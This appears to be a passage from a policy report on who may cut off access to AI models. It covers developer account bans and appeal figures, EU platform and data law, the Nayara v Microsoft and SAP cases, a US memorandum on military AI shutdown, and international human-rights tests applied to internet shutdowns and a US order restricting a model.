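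A business customer at least has a contract with the developer. Anthropic said it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, had used it in ways Anthropic's terms forbid. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. OpenAI could easily do without Claude, since it makes its own models.

Windsurf, a small maker of coding software, was more vulnerable. In June 2025 it lost most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, while the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf complained publicly and sought capacity from other suppliers. It regained direct access in July, after a different company had bought Windsurf. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer, and standard terms often let a supplier reduce or end service at short notice.

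Competition law might help a customer like Windsurf if the developer were dominant. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court was reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with its rivals. European law is stricter on dominant companies. In *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), the EU's highest court made it easier to challenge one that refuses access to a platform it built for others to use, which fairly describes an API. The customer would still have to prove dominance, which is difficult while several developers sell comparable models.

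Competition authorities can act quickly when they find that a company is dominant. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about three weeks before the rules were due to take full effect.

People a developer never accepted as customers have no contract to enforce. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and it widened the group on 2 June. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security specialists. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for such tiers, since they let a developer vet users and control the setting in which they work. But a hospital without access has to defend itself without the tool, and it may not know why other hospitals qualified. Even some researchers with access told RUSI's author or others in the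 field that they did not understand what kind of access they had. A developer could answer much of this criticism by publishing its criteria and giving each rejected applicant a reason.

A user who pays for one model and receives another may have a claim under consumer law, which in the United States forbids deceptive business practices. The claim is weaker if the company disclosed the switch somewhere in its documentation, as OpenAI did. Publicity has worked faster, and in the case of Fable 5's hidden limit it worked within a day.

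### What the appeals figures show

Anthropic has published figures on its account closures and appeals every six months. The table combines the latest figures with those in its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the latter's January 2026 edition. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
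|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Closures rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. A less accurate detection system or more lenient reviewers could produce that pattern. Anthropic does not break down closures by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved dangerous requests rather than spam or a user in an unsupported country.

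The success rate is also a poor guide to the 96% or so of closures that nobody appealed. If 10.6% of all closures in early 2026 had been wrong, Anthropic would have unfairly shut out 1.2 million people. That figure is almost certainly too high, because someone who opens hundreds of fake accounts rarely appeals. But some honest users don't appeal either, so the 42,000 successful appeals probably understate the number of mistakes.

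An outside auditor could settle this cheaply by checking a random sample of closures that nobody appealed. If the auditor examined 1,000 and found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%, which on 11 million closures means roughly 110,000 to 330,000 people. Anthropic could also publish how long appeals take, how many are still waiting and whether a person reads each one.

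According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a user who wants to appeal a ban must log in to the closed account and fill out a form. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. Users banned for breaking its usage policy can still export their data, which is valuable to anyone who keeps work there.

No AI Lockout, an anonymous and openly partisan campaign site, points out that a public post can sometimes make a company reconsider a case. It rightly adds that this helps people with an audience and leaves everyone else waiting for a reply to the form they submitted.

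### Whether EU platform rules reach AI developers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives many users of online services rights that Anthropic does not promise on its form. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give a specific reason when it closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. An online platform, which also spreads users' information to the public, must let users complain for free for at least six months after its decision, and it may not use software alone to decide those complaints. The user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform does not have to follow that body's decision.

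These rules apply only partly to AI developers. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that "some aspects" of the Claude.ai service fall within the act, and treats the rest as outside it. A feature that lets users publish conversations looks like an online platform, but a private conversation does not, because it isn't shared with the public. Saving a user's past conversations could reasonably count as hosting. If so, a European whose account Anthropic closed over the content of those conversations would be entitled to a reason, but perhaps not to use the complaints system.

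The act does not help people if a developer withholds a model or excludes companies with Chinese owners, because neither decision restricts anything a user has posted. Secretly weakened answers probably fall outside it for the same reason. An Amsterdam court ruled in July 2024 that X had broken the act by limiting the visibility of a user's account without properly explaining why. A chatbot user who is secretly given worse answers faces a similar hidden restriction but would struggle to rely on that ruling.

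European data protection law may fill part of the gap. It gives people a right to human review of decisions that software makes alone and that affect them significantly. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, after finding that the human role in the decisions was little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who could not work without an AI coding tool might make the same argument. Someone who used an AI tool to plan holidays would find it much harder to show a significant effect.

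### Nayara Energy against Microsoft and SAP

A dispute over ordinary office software shows what a business customer can achieve in court. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft stopped serving Nayara on 22 July, according to Verdictum's *Nayara Energy vs Microsoft Corporation*. Employees lost access to their email and the company data they kept on Microsoft's servers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that they turned to Rediff, an Indian company, to stay in touch with each other.

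Microsoft was trying to comply with EU law, but Nayara objected that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. It then asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order under a law that lets judges protect one side of a dispute before arbitrators hear it. According to the record in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), nobody appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing on 28 July. The judge called on Microsoft to respond.

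Two days later Microsoft had restored the services. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if it had another complaint. The court never ruled on whether Microsoft could suspend the services, although Nayara afterwards announced a decision in its favour and the headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated this. The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner, but the company was also talking to the EU about continuing service to Nayara, and it is unclear which mattered more.

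Nayara had a longer dispute with SAP, a German company whose software it used to run its business. SAP's Indian subsidiary stopped providing support on 24 July 2025. The subsidiary's contract disclaimed responsibility if export laws, including those of the EU, forced it to suspend the service. SAP also argued that helping Nayara could expose it to criminal penalties in Germany. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Justice Bansal (2025) refused an immediate order on 23 September because SAP had not yet had a chance to reply in writing.

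A different judge, Vikas Mahajan, ordered SAP India to restore everything on 21 September 2026, almost 14 months after the cut-off. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that he found an apparent breach of contract, because the agreement put Indian law above foreign rules wherever the two conflicted. He also treated the Indian subsidiary as separate from its German parent and gave weight to Nayara's role in meeting about 8% of India's energy needs. The order was temporary, not a final judgment. On 18 November Amar Ujala's *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026) reported an order to continue the support.

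An AI customer would often be in a weaker position than Nayara, which had an Indian supplier, a contract that favoured Indian law, and a refinery the country needed. A design studio that bought access directly from an American developer might have none of these advantages. A local court would also have trouble enforcing an order if the developer ran the model abroad and had no local subsidiary. But the studio could probably switch to another model in days, whereas a refiner cannot quickly replace the software that runs its business.

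Before they sign a contract, large customers can ask for a notice period, written reasons, a copy of their data and quick access to a court. They can also ask the developer to resist unjustified government orders. RUSI mentions that Microsoft publicly promised Europeans in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Such a promise would not have helped Nayara, because Microsoft was applying European law to an Indian customer.

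### What a company's own overseers can do

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an internal body meant to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit, but neither offers customers a way to appeal.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company chose the first trustees, who have since elected their own successors in consultation with it. Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Their main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Under the original design, Anthropic must also give them advance notice of certain decisions that could significantly change the company.

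The trustees cannot order Anthropic to reopen an account or release a model. They could replace directors who kept defending an unjustified restriction, and the new board could instruct the managers to lift it. This might work if Anthropic refused for years to let hospitals use a model that could protect them, but it would be too slow and drastic for a customer who lost access last week.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. Since an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, it has been able to require extra safety measures or halt a release. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints the committee from among its own members. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major models. The committee depends heavily on staff to report problems, so OpenAI's dismissal of three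 safety researchers in October 2026 may have made its job harder.

Neither body's published powers cover wrongful restrictions. If OpenAI's committee halts a model for a poor reason, nobody outside the company can overrule it, and the public may never learn that the model was ready. This is defensible for a release decision, because a mistaken delay usually does less damage than a catastrophe. It makes less sense when a developer withdraws a customer's access over a disputed contract term.

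Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to it, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it hears only a tiny fraction of the appeals and depends on Meta for funding. An AI developer could create a smaller panel for business customers and a random sample of closed accounts. The panel would need access to the developer's logs and the power to restore service within days. The developer could keep an account closed for longer if it showed the panel evidence of a serious danger.

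### Who should hold the switch for military AI

The US government also buys AI, and it does not want a supplier to be able to cut it off. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and a week before the export order. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend.

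The memorandum and its fact sheet seem to differ on what a company may do with government permission. In the memorandum, the phrase "knowledge and approval" seems to apply only to modifying a system, so a company might not be allowed to disable one even if officials agree. The fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), allows companies to disable, degrade or modify systems with prior approval.

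A contract alone also cannot do what the memorandum asks, because the developer could still breach it and cut off a hosted model. To prevent that, the government would have to run the weights on machines it or an independent host controls. Even then, the developer may have trained the model to refuse certain tasks. In Just Security, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center points to this tension between wanting as much commercial AI as possible and fearing the choices suppliers build into it.

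As a penalty, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become terms in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year where it needs the supplier, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress, and it gives companies no right to a hearing before they lose a contract.

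A company that refused to help with illegal surveillance could argue that it was following the memorandum, which forbids such surveillance. But the executive branch would be the first to decide what counts as illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

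There are good reasons to let developers refuse some uses. A developer may know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets, and should not have to sell it for a use it believes will kill the wrong people. A supplier may also be the only outsider who learns of an abuse. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but he warns in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. If they do not, a supplier's refusal might stop an unlawful programme that Congress had not heard about. The government also has other suppliers, and the memorandum tells agencies to use several.

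The case against letting a developer cut off access is strongest once armed forces rely on its system. Nobody elected the executives of an AI company, and they do not answer for a failed operation. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink satellite coverage for a Ukrainian naval drone attack near Crimea. Someone who thinks Musk was right to worry about escalation can still object to a businessman making that decision for a country at war. If a developer can shut a system off remotely, a hostile state that broke into its network could also do so.

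These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because declining to supply a system is different from disabling it during an operation. A developer could list the uses it refuses before signing, and officials who found the list unacceptable could choose another supplier. Once the contract began, the government would control the servers and the developer would be unable to switch the model off. The developer could still decline to renew the contract, with enough notice for the forces to change supplier.

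Under this arrangement, a developer with no access to the servers cannot see whether the government is keeping its promises. Inspectors with security clearances would have to check the logs, and the developer's staff would need a protected way to report suspected violations to them. The arrangement also leaves open who decides what a lawful use is when the contract doesn't define it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set those limits. That seems better than leaving them to a company's terms of service or to the officials who want to use the model.

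Congress would also have to reconcile the memorandum with any shutdown law. The House kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to restrict or stop their models, which the memorandum would take away for military systems. For copies that the armed forces run themselves, the law could require a named commander to hold the shutdown control and record each time anyone used it or refused a request to use it.

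## International standards and the people affected abroad

The June order cut off Fable users abroad. Those who aren't US citizens have no representative in Congress and no rights under the US Constitution, but international human rights law protects people whatever their nationality. It also includes detailed rules on what governments may do in an emergency. Courts have applied some of those rules to internet shutdowns, the closest precedent for switching off a hosted AI model.

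### The rules, and which of them bind

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 countries have ratified, including the United States. Under Article 19, a state may limit freedom of expression if the limit is provided by law and necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals. Under Article 4, a state may go further and suspend many rights altogether, which lawyers call derogation. The state must first officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and even then it may not suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

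The Covenant binds the countries that ratified it, but its wording is brief, so lawyers rely on two guides. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out how the experts who monitor the Covenant read Article 4. Courts often give their reading weight, but governments are not legally obliged to accept it. The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are more detailed, but they are not a treaty and have less authority than the General Comment. Legal experts drafted them at a meeting in Sicily in 1984, and the Netherlands passed them to the UN in a *Note verbale* (1984). They then appeared as a document of the UN Economic and Social Council.

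| Test | What a reviewer asks | Binding rule | What the guides add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Did a law already in force allow this? | Article 19 | The law must be clear and accessible to everyone |
| Necessity | Does the measure answer a real danger to a permitted interest? | Article 19; "strictly required" in Article 4 | The state has to prove it |
| Proportionality | Would a milder measure have worked? | Implied by both articles | The state may use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires |
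| Non-discrimination | Does it single people out without good reason? | Articles 2 and 26; a shorter list in Article 4 | Some protection survives every emergency |
| Time limit | When does it end? | Implied by Article 4 | The legislature should regularly review whether the measure is still needed |
| Notification | Has the state told other countries what it suspended and why? | Article 4 only | The notice should include full information and a clear explanation |

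A government that restricts an AI model will usually be relying on Article 19 of the Covenant, which permits limits on freedom of expression, rather than on a derogation, which suspends rights. The Human Rights Committee thinks ordinary limits on rights are generally enough even in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident, and the United States did not announce a derogation in June. Oddly, a state that openly suspends rights must immediately explain itself to every other party to the Covenant, while a state that claims to be acting within the ordinary rules need not tell them anything.

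### Togo and Nigeria lose in court

Citizens of most West African countries can take their governments to the court of the regional bloc, ECOWAS, without suing at home first. Togo's government cut off the internet in September 2017, during protests demanding limits on presidential terms. Seven organisations and a journalist sued in the ECOWAS court. The government did not deny the shutdown but argued that hate speech online could have led to civil war.

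In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court held that internet access is a "derivative right", protected because people need it to exercise freedom of expression. The court accepted that national security can justify a restriction. But Togo could not name any law that had allowed its internet shutdown, so the shutdown failed the test of legality. The court awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs, about $3,400, and told Togo to prevent another such shutdown.

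Because the case ended there, the judges did not decide whether the danger was real or whether a narrower measure would have contained it. They also declined to condemn a draft law that, according to the applicants, would let the government shut down the internet at will. A government could meet the main objection in the ruling by passing a law that gives it very broad shutdown powers.

Nigeria lost for the same reason. It suspended Twitter in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The court soon issued an interim order that barred the government from punishing people for using Twitter but left the ban in place, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2021). Nigeria had already lifted the ban in January 2022 when the court's final judgment ordered it to end the suspension that July, according to Access Now (2022).

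The late judgment still had some value. The ECOWAS judges ruled that the ban was unlawful and told Nigeria not to repeat it. An American court might have dismissed the case as moot, and the same could have happened to Legion's lawsuit over Fable. In passages Chima quotes in *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria (2022)*, the ECOWAS judges also treated access to a single company's service as part of freedom of expression. They refused to award damages because the applicants had not proved their losses from the ban. In *Judgment*, Media Defence, which acted for some of the applicants, welcomed both the finding against the government and the order to change Nigerian law.

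Togo restricted the internet again when protests broke out in June 2025, blocking Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the annual count of shutdowns by the campaign group Access Now, that the government also slowed the internet until it was practically useless, from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September. They recorded two shutdowns in Nigeria in 2025.

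### India's rules on paper

Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the communications blackout that India's government imposed on Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court held that the government could shut down the internet completely if the shutdown was lawful, temporary, necessary and proportionate, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020). The court also required officials to publish every shutdown order so that people could challenge it.

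Kashmir's 4G mobile service stayed off for 550 days, until February 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*. When three petitioners went back to the Supreme Court of India (2020) to ask for 4G, the judges referred the question to a committee of three senior officials. Almost four years later, the committee's orders were still secret. Newslaundry (2024) reported that an exasperated bench told the authorities such orders were "not meant to be put in the cupboard".

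Other parts of India also ignored the ruling. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that 11 of 18 states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022 did not publish their orders. Meghalaya's government admitted that it had never heard of the judgment, according to Verfassungsblog's *Why don't they just stop stopping the internet?* Scroll.in reported that the Supreme Court dismissed a petition to enforce its own guidelines (*Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*).

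But the ruling did help some people. In 2022 West Bengal cut off the internet to stop cheating in school exams, and published its order only after somebody sued. Once the High Court could read the order, it suspended the shutdown as disproportionate. In 2024 the national government changed its telecoms rules to require that shutdown orders be published, limited in time and reviewed. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, still finds large gaps between those rules and what states do. For instance, Assam later issued orders with no end date, under a law that was no longer in force, according to InternetShutdowns.in's *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran*.

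### What 313 shutdowns say about the rulings

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Blocks on particular platforms, which most resemble a restriction on one AI model, rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025. Neither a few judgments nor the UN Human Rights Council's 2016 condemnation of deliberate internet disruption (Internet Society, 2026) has reversed the worldwide trend.

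The total is a poor measure of any particular ruling's effect, though. Myanmar, where a military junta is fighting a civil war, accounted for 95 of the 313 shutdowns, and no court there is likely to stop the junta. India accounted for another 65, its lowest number since 2017. The *Bhasin* judgment may have contributed to that fall, but so may calmer politics. The ECOWAS Court has authority over only about a dozen countries. Four of them had a total of six shutdowns, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the court.

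The count also includes lawful shutdowns. The United States appears in it for the first time because TikTok was unavailable there for 14 hours in January 2025, under a law that Congress passed and the Supreme Court upheld. Some of the increase may come from better monitoring, since volunteers and measurement projects now detect shutdowns they might once have missed.

### How governments behaved in the pandemic

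COVID-19 was a broader test because nearly every government took emergency measures at once. Amanda Edgell, Jean Lachapelle, Anna Lührmann and Seraphine Maerz, of the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, tracked how 144 countries responded between March and December 2020. Researchers looked for seven kinds of violation of international standards and graded how serious each was. These included discriminatory measures, emergency measures without a time limit, abusive enforcement, and restrictions on the media or the legislature.

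V-Dem's 2021 report on democracy found that nine democracies committed major violations of international standards during the Covid-19 pandemic and 23 committed moderate ones. Fifty-five autocracies also committed major or moderate violations, bringing the total to 87 of the 144 countries studied. About two-thirds of the 144 restricted the media. V-Dem found no sign that violating the standards reduced Covid-19 deaths, although governments that censor the press may also hide deaths.

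Most democracies stayed within the standards or broke them only slightly, even though hardly any faced an international court that could have ruled in time. Their own courts, parliaments and newspapers were probably much of the reason. The media figure is the most worrying for AI, because people abroad usually learn of an American restriction from the press.

### Is using a model a form of expression?

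Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. People seek information when they ask a model to explain a medical diagnosis, and prepare to impart it when they use one to draft a political speech. The ECOWAS Court's reasoning about Twitter covers both uses. It did not matter to the judges that Nigerians could still use Facebook, so it should not matter that Fable's users could switch to another model, except in assessing how much harm the restriction did.

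The argument is weaker when a model acts instead of answering questions. A company that has an AI agent test its network for security holes is using a tool, much as it would use a scanner, and the June order issued by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was aimed at that kind of ability. A sensible court would ask what the restriction stopped people from doing. An order that disabled only hacking functions might hardly affect expression, but the June order also stopped people from asking ordinary questions.

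Someone who loses an AI tool they used for work may have a stronger claim under the right to work than under freedom of expression. In 2025 the ECOWAS Court found that Senegal's internet shutdowns of 2023 had violated both rights. The right to work is in a separate UN covenant on economic and social rights, which the United States has signed but never ratified.

### What a state owes to users abroad

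The Covenant requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long maintained that a person must meet both conditions, which excludes the German accountant. The Human Rights Committee reads the phrase more broadly and includes anyone within a state's power or effective control. That reading covers a prisoner at a military base overseas, but it is hard to argue that Washington controls someone because it can switch off their software.

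A better argument rests on where the government acted. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two people who lived outside Britain complained that its intelligence services might have intercepted their messages. The European Court of Human Rights let them sue because any interception and searching would have taken place in Britain. Similarly, Lutnick's order applied to a company in California, and the harm abroad followed from that. The ruling does not bind the United States, but it would matter if a British minister closed a data centre that served customers in Germany, using a power like the one Alex Sobel proposed.

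If every foreign user could claim a right to a hosted service, a government might have to explain itself to hundreds of millions of people before it could stop a dangerous export. States have always been free to refuse to sell weapons abroad without giving the buyers a hearing. But cutting off people who already depend on a service does more harm than refusing to provide it in the first place.

Cross-border restrictions can also miss their target. Rosson and Anthonio describe how Thailand cut off internet and electricity to parts of Myanmar in 2025 to stop online scams. The scam centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. A hostile intelligence service would likewise find it easier to get round a ban on foreign users than a small business would.

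Even a foreign user with a good argument would have trouble finding anyone to decide it.

| Forum | Who can complain | Could it hear a case about the June order? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals | No, because the US has not accepted individual complaints | Publish its views |
| The same committee | Other governments | Yes, because the US has accepted complaints from states that have done the same | Seek a settlement and report |
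| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Individuals and groups | Possibly, once they had tried the US courts | Make recommendations |
| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals | No, because the US is not a member | Issue binding judgments |
| ECOWAS Court | Individuals and groups | No, because the US is not a member | Issue binding judgments |

Individuals could not enforce the Covenant directly in American courts either, because the United States ratified it on that understanding. A complaint from another government looks the most promising in theory. Canada, for example, has accepted the procedure and could have complained on behalf of Canadian engineers who worked at Anthropic. In practice, governments avoid accusing their allies in this way, and Canada would probably have achieved more by raising the matter directly with the White House.

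### The June order under the six tests

Legality is a close call for the United States. It would do better on this test than Togo or Nigeria because Lutnick cited a statute, but the Siracusa Principles also require legal rules to be clear and accessible. Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, so a foreign customer who read the published rules in May could not have predicted the order.

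Whether the order meets the necessity requirement depends on which account of the jailbreak is true. The Siracusa Principles allow a state to invoke national security only against force or the threat of force, not against "relatively isolated threats to law and order". If Fable's safeguards had failed as badly as David Sacks claimed, a foreign military could have used the model as a weapon, and the order would have had a proper aim. If Anthropic's account is right, the danger was too small to justify invoking national security. The government has the burden of proof and has published no evidence, so the order fails the requirement on the public record.

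The order fails most clearly on proportionality. Even if such a broad order was defensible for the first weekend, it was much harder to defend for 18 days. It had no end date, and no legislature reviewed whether it was still needed.

Article 4 does not list nationality among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, so a state that formally suspended rights would have more freedom to treat foreigners differently. When rights are not suspended, the Human Rights Committee has treated nationality as a protected status since 1989, when it found that France had wrongly paid Senegalese veterans of its army smaller pensions than French ones. A state may still distinguish by nationality if it has an objective reason. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a reason to exclude some people, but it does not explain why a ban would also cover Canadians.

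Anthropic's foreign engineers in California have the strongest claim. They live in the United States, so even the US government accepts that the Covenant protects them. They could also rely on Article 26, which guarantees equal treatment under any law, so they would not have to show that their work counts as expression.

The duty to notify other countries did not apply, because the United States had not suspended any rights, but a similar duty would have been useful. Just Security pointed out that allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A short confidential explanation would have helped them decide what to do about the flaw and the lost access.

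### How allies reacted

European politicians treated the order as a warning about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security also pointed out that the White House did to its allies what its own memorandum of 5 June forbids suppliers to do to American forces.

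G7 leaders met in France days after the order, and Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both attended. According to RUSI, the Europeans did not discuss the directive with them there. The main news from the meeting was that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. Allied governments do not appear to have been on the list of users who regained access to Mythos on 26 June, so they probably had to wait four more days.

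Governments seem to have put more effort into finding alternatives than into protesting. RUSI mentions a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European Commission package to support European AI and cloud computing. Neither could have been put together in the few days after the order, so the order did not cause them, but it gave their supporters a vivid example.

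Countries that cannot afford a frontier model may turn to open-weight ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Open-weight models would protect users from a sudden cut-off, but no government could stop one that turned out to be dangerous. Shutdowns that foreigners regard as arbitrary therefore make later, justified ones less effective, because they push more users towards open-weight models.

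### What the AI treaty adds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it the day it opened, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. The treaty requires governments to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and to consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with those rights.

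The treaty would have done little for Fable's users. It deals mainly with harm that AI systems cause, not harm from losing access to one. Article 3 also lets a government exclude activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law, including the Covenant, but the Covenant gives the users no forum in which to bring a claim. The treaty has no court of its own. Its members report to a conference of the parties and settle disagreements by negotiation.

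The EU's recall power is more practical because a company can challenge its use in EU courts. But it covers only models on the European market, and the EU cannot use it to make the US government restore a model.

### Recognising each other's tests

Rasser proposes that allied countries accept one another's security reviews. They would first recognize one another's evaluations, then agree on common testing standards, and align export controls only in the long term. An existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement could form the core, and Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

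Allies would gain some insight into American models they already depend on but mostly cannot test in depth. Developers would avoid repeating the same review in every country. RUSI adds that companies that now negotiate with governments one by one could resist pressure more easily by pointing to a shared standard.

Export controls come last in Rasser's plan, which is a problem for anyone worried about a repeat of June, when the United States used one to cut off its allies. Recognition could also work against foreign users, since an ally that had agreed to accept American findings would find it awkward to dispute one. An ally also has no reason to trust a review by an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

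A smaller agreement could come first. A government that restricted a model used in partner countries would send its evidence to those countries' testing institutes within 24 hours, so they could repeat the test. The institutes would have no veto, so the restriction could start at once. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could have examined Amazon's jailbreak over that first weekend. If it had found the danger exaggerated, the British government would have had specific findings to give Washington. The main obstacle is secrecy, because each additional institute that receives a working jailbreak could leak it.

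### Do standards matter without a court?

Sceptics of international standards have plenty of evidence. Togo lost in court and slowed the internet again five years later. Indian officials ignored their own Supreme Court, which has far more power over them than any UN committee has over the United States. In November 2025 the United States did not attend the UN Human Rights Council's regular review of its record, so disapproval from experts in Geneva is unlikely to persuade it to restore an AI model.

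The usual reply is that standards such as the six tests work by giving judges, reporters and legislators terms in which to criticise an order. The judges in West Bengal stopped a shutdown after asking whether it was proportionate. Officials in Delhi later copied several of the Supreme Court's requirements into binding rules. Rosson and Anthonio report that lawmakers in Bangladesh have proposed a ban on internet shutdowns, and that Kenyan groups have challenged four shutdowns in their country's High Court.

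This reply is convincing only where a domestic institution is willing to use the tests. The tests also help foreigners less than citizens, because judges and legislators rarely defend the interests of people who live elsewhere. The *AI Kill Switch Act* illustrates both limits. It requires emergency action to be proportionate, much as the Siracusa Principles do, but only the company can challenge an order. Congress could let any customer who lost access challenge it, including customers abroad, and tell judges to count harm to foreign users when assessing proportionality. The German accountant could then challenge an order in an American court, which the Covenant has not made possible.
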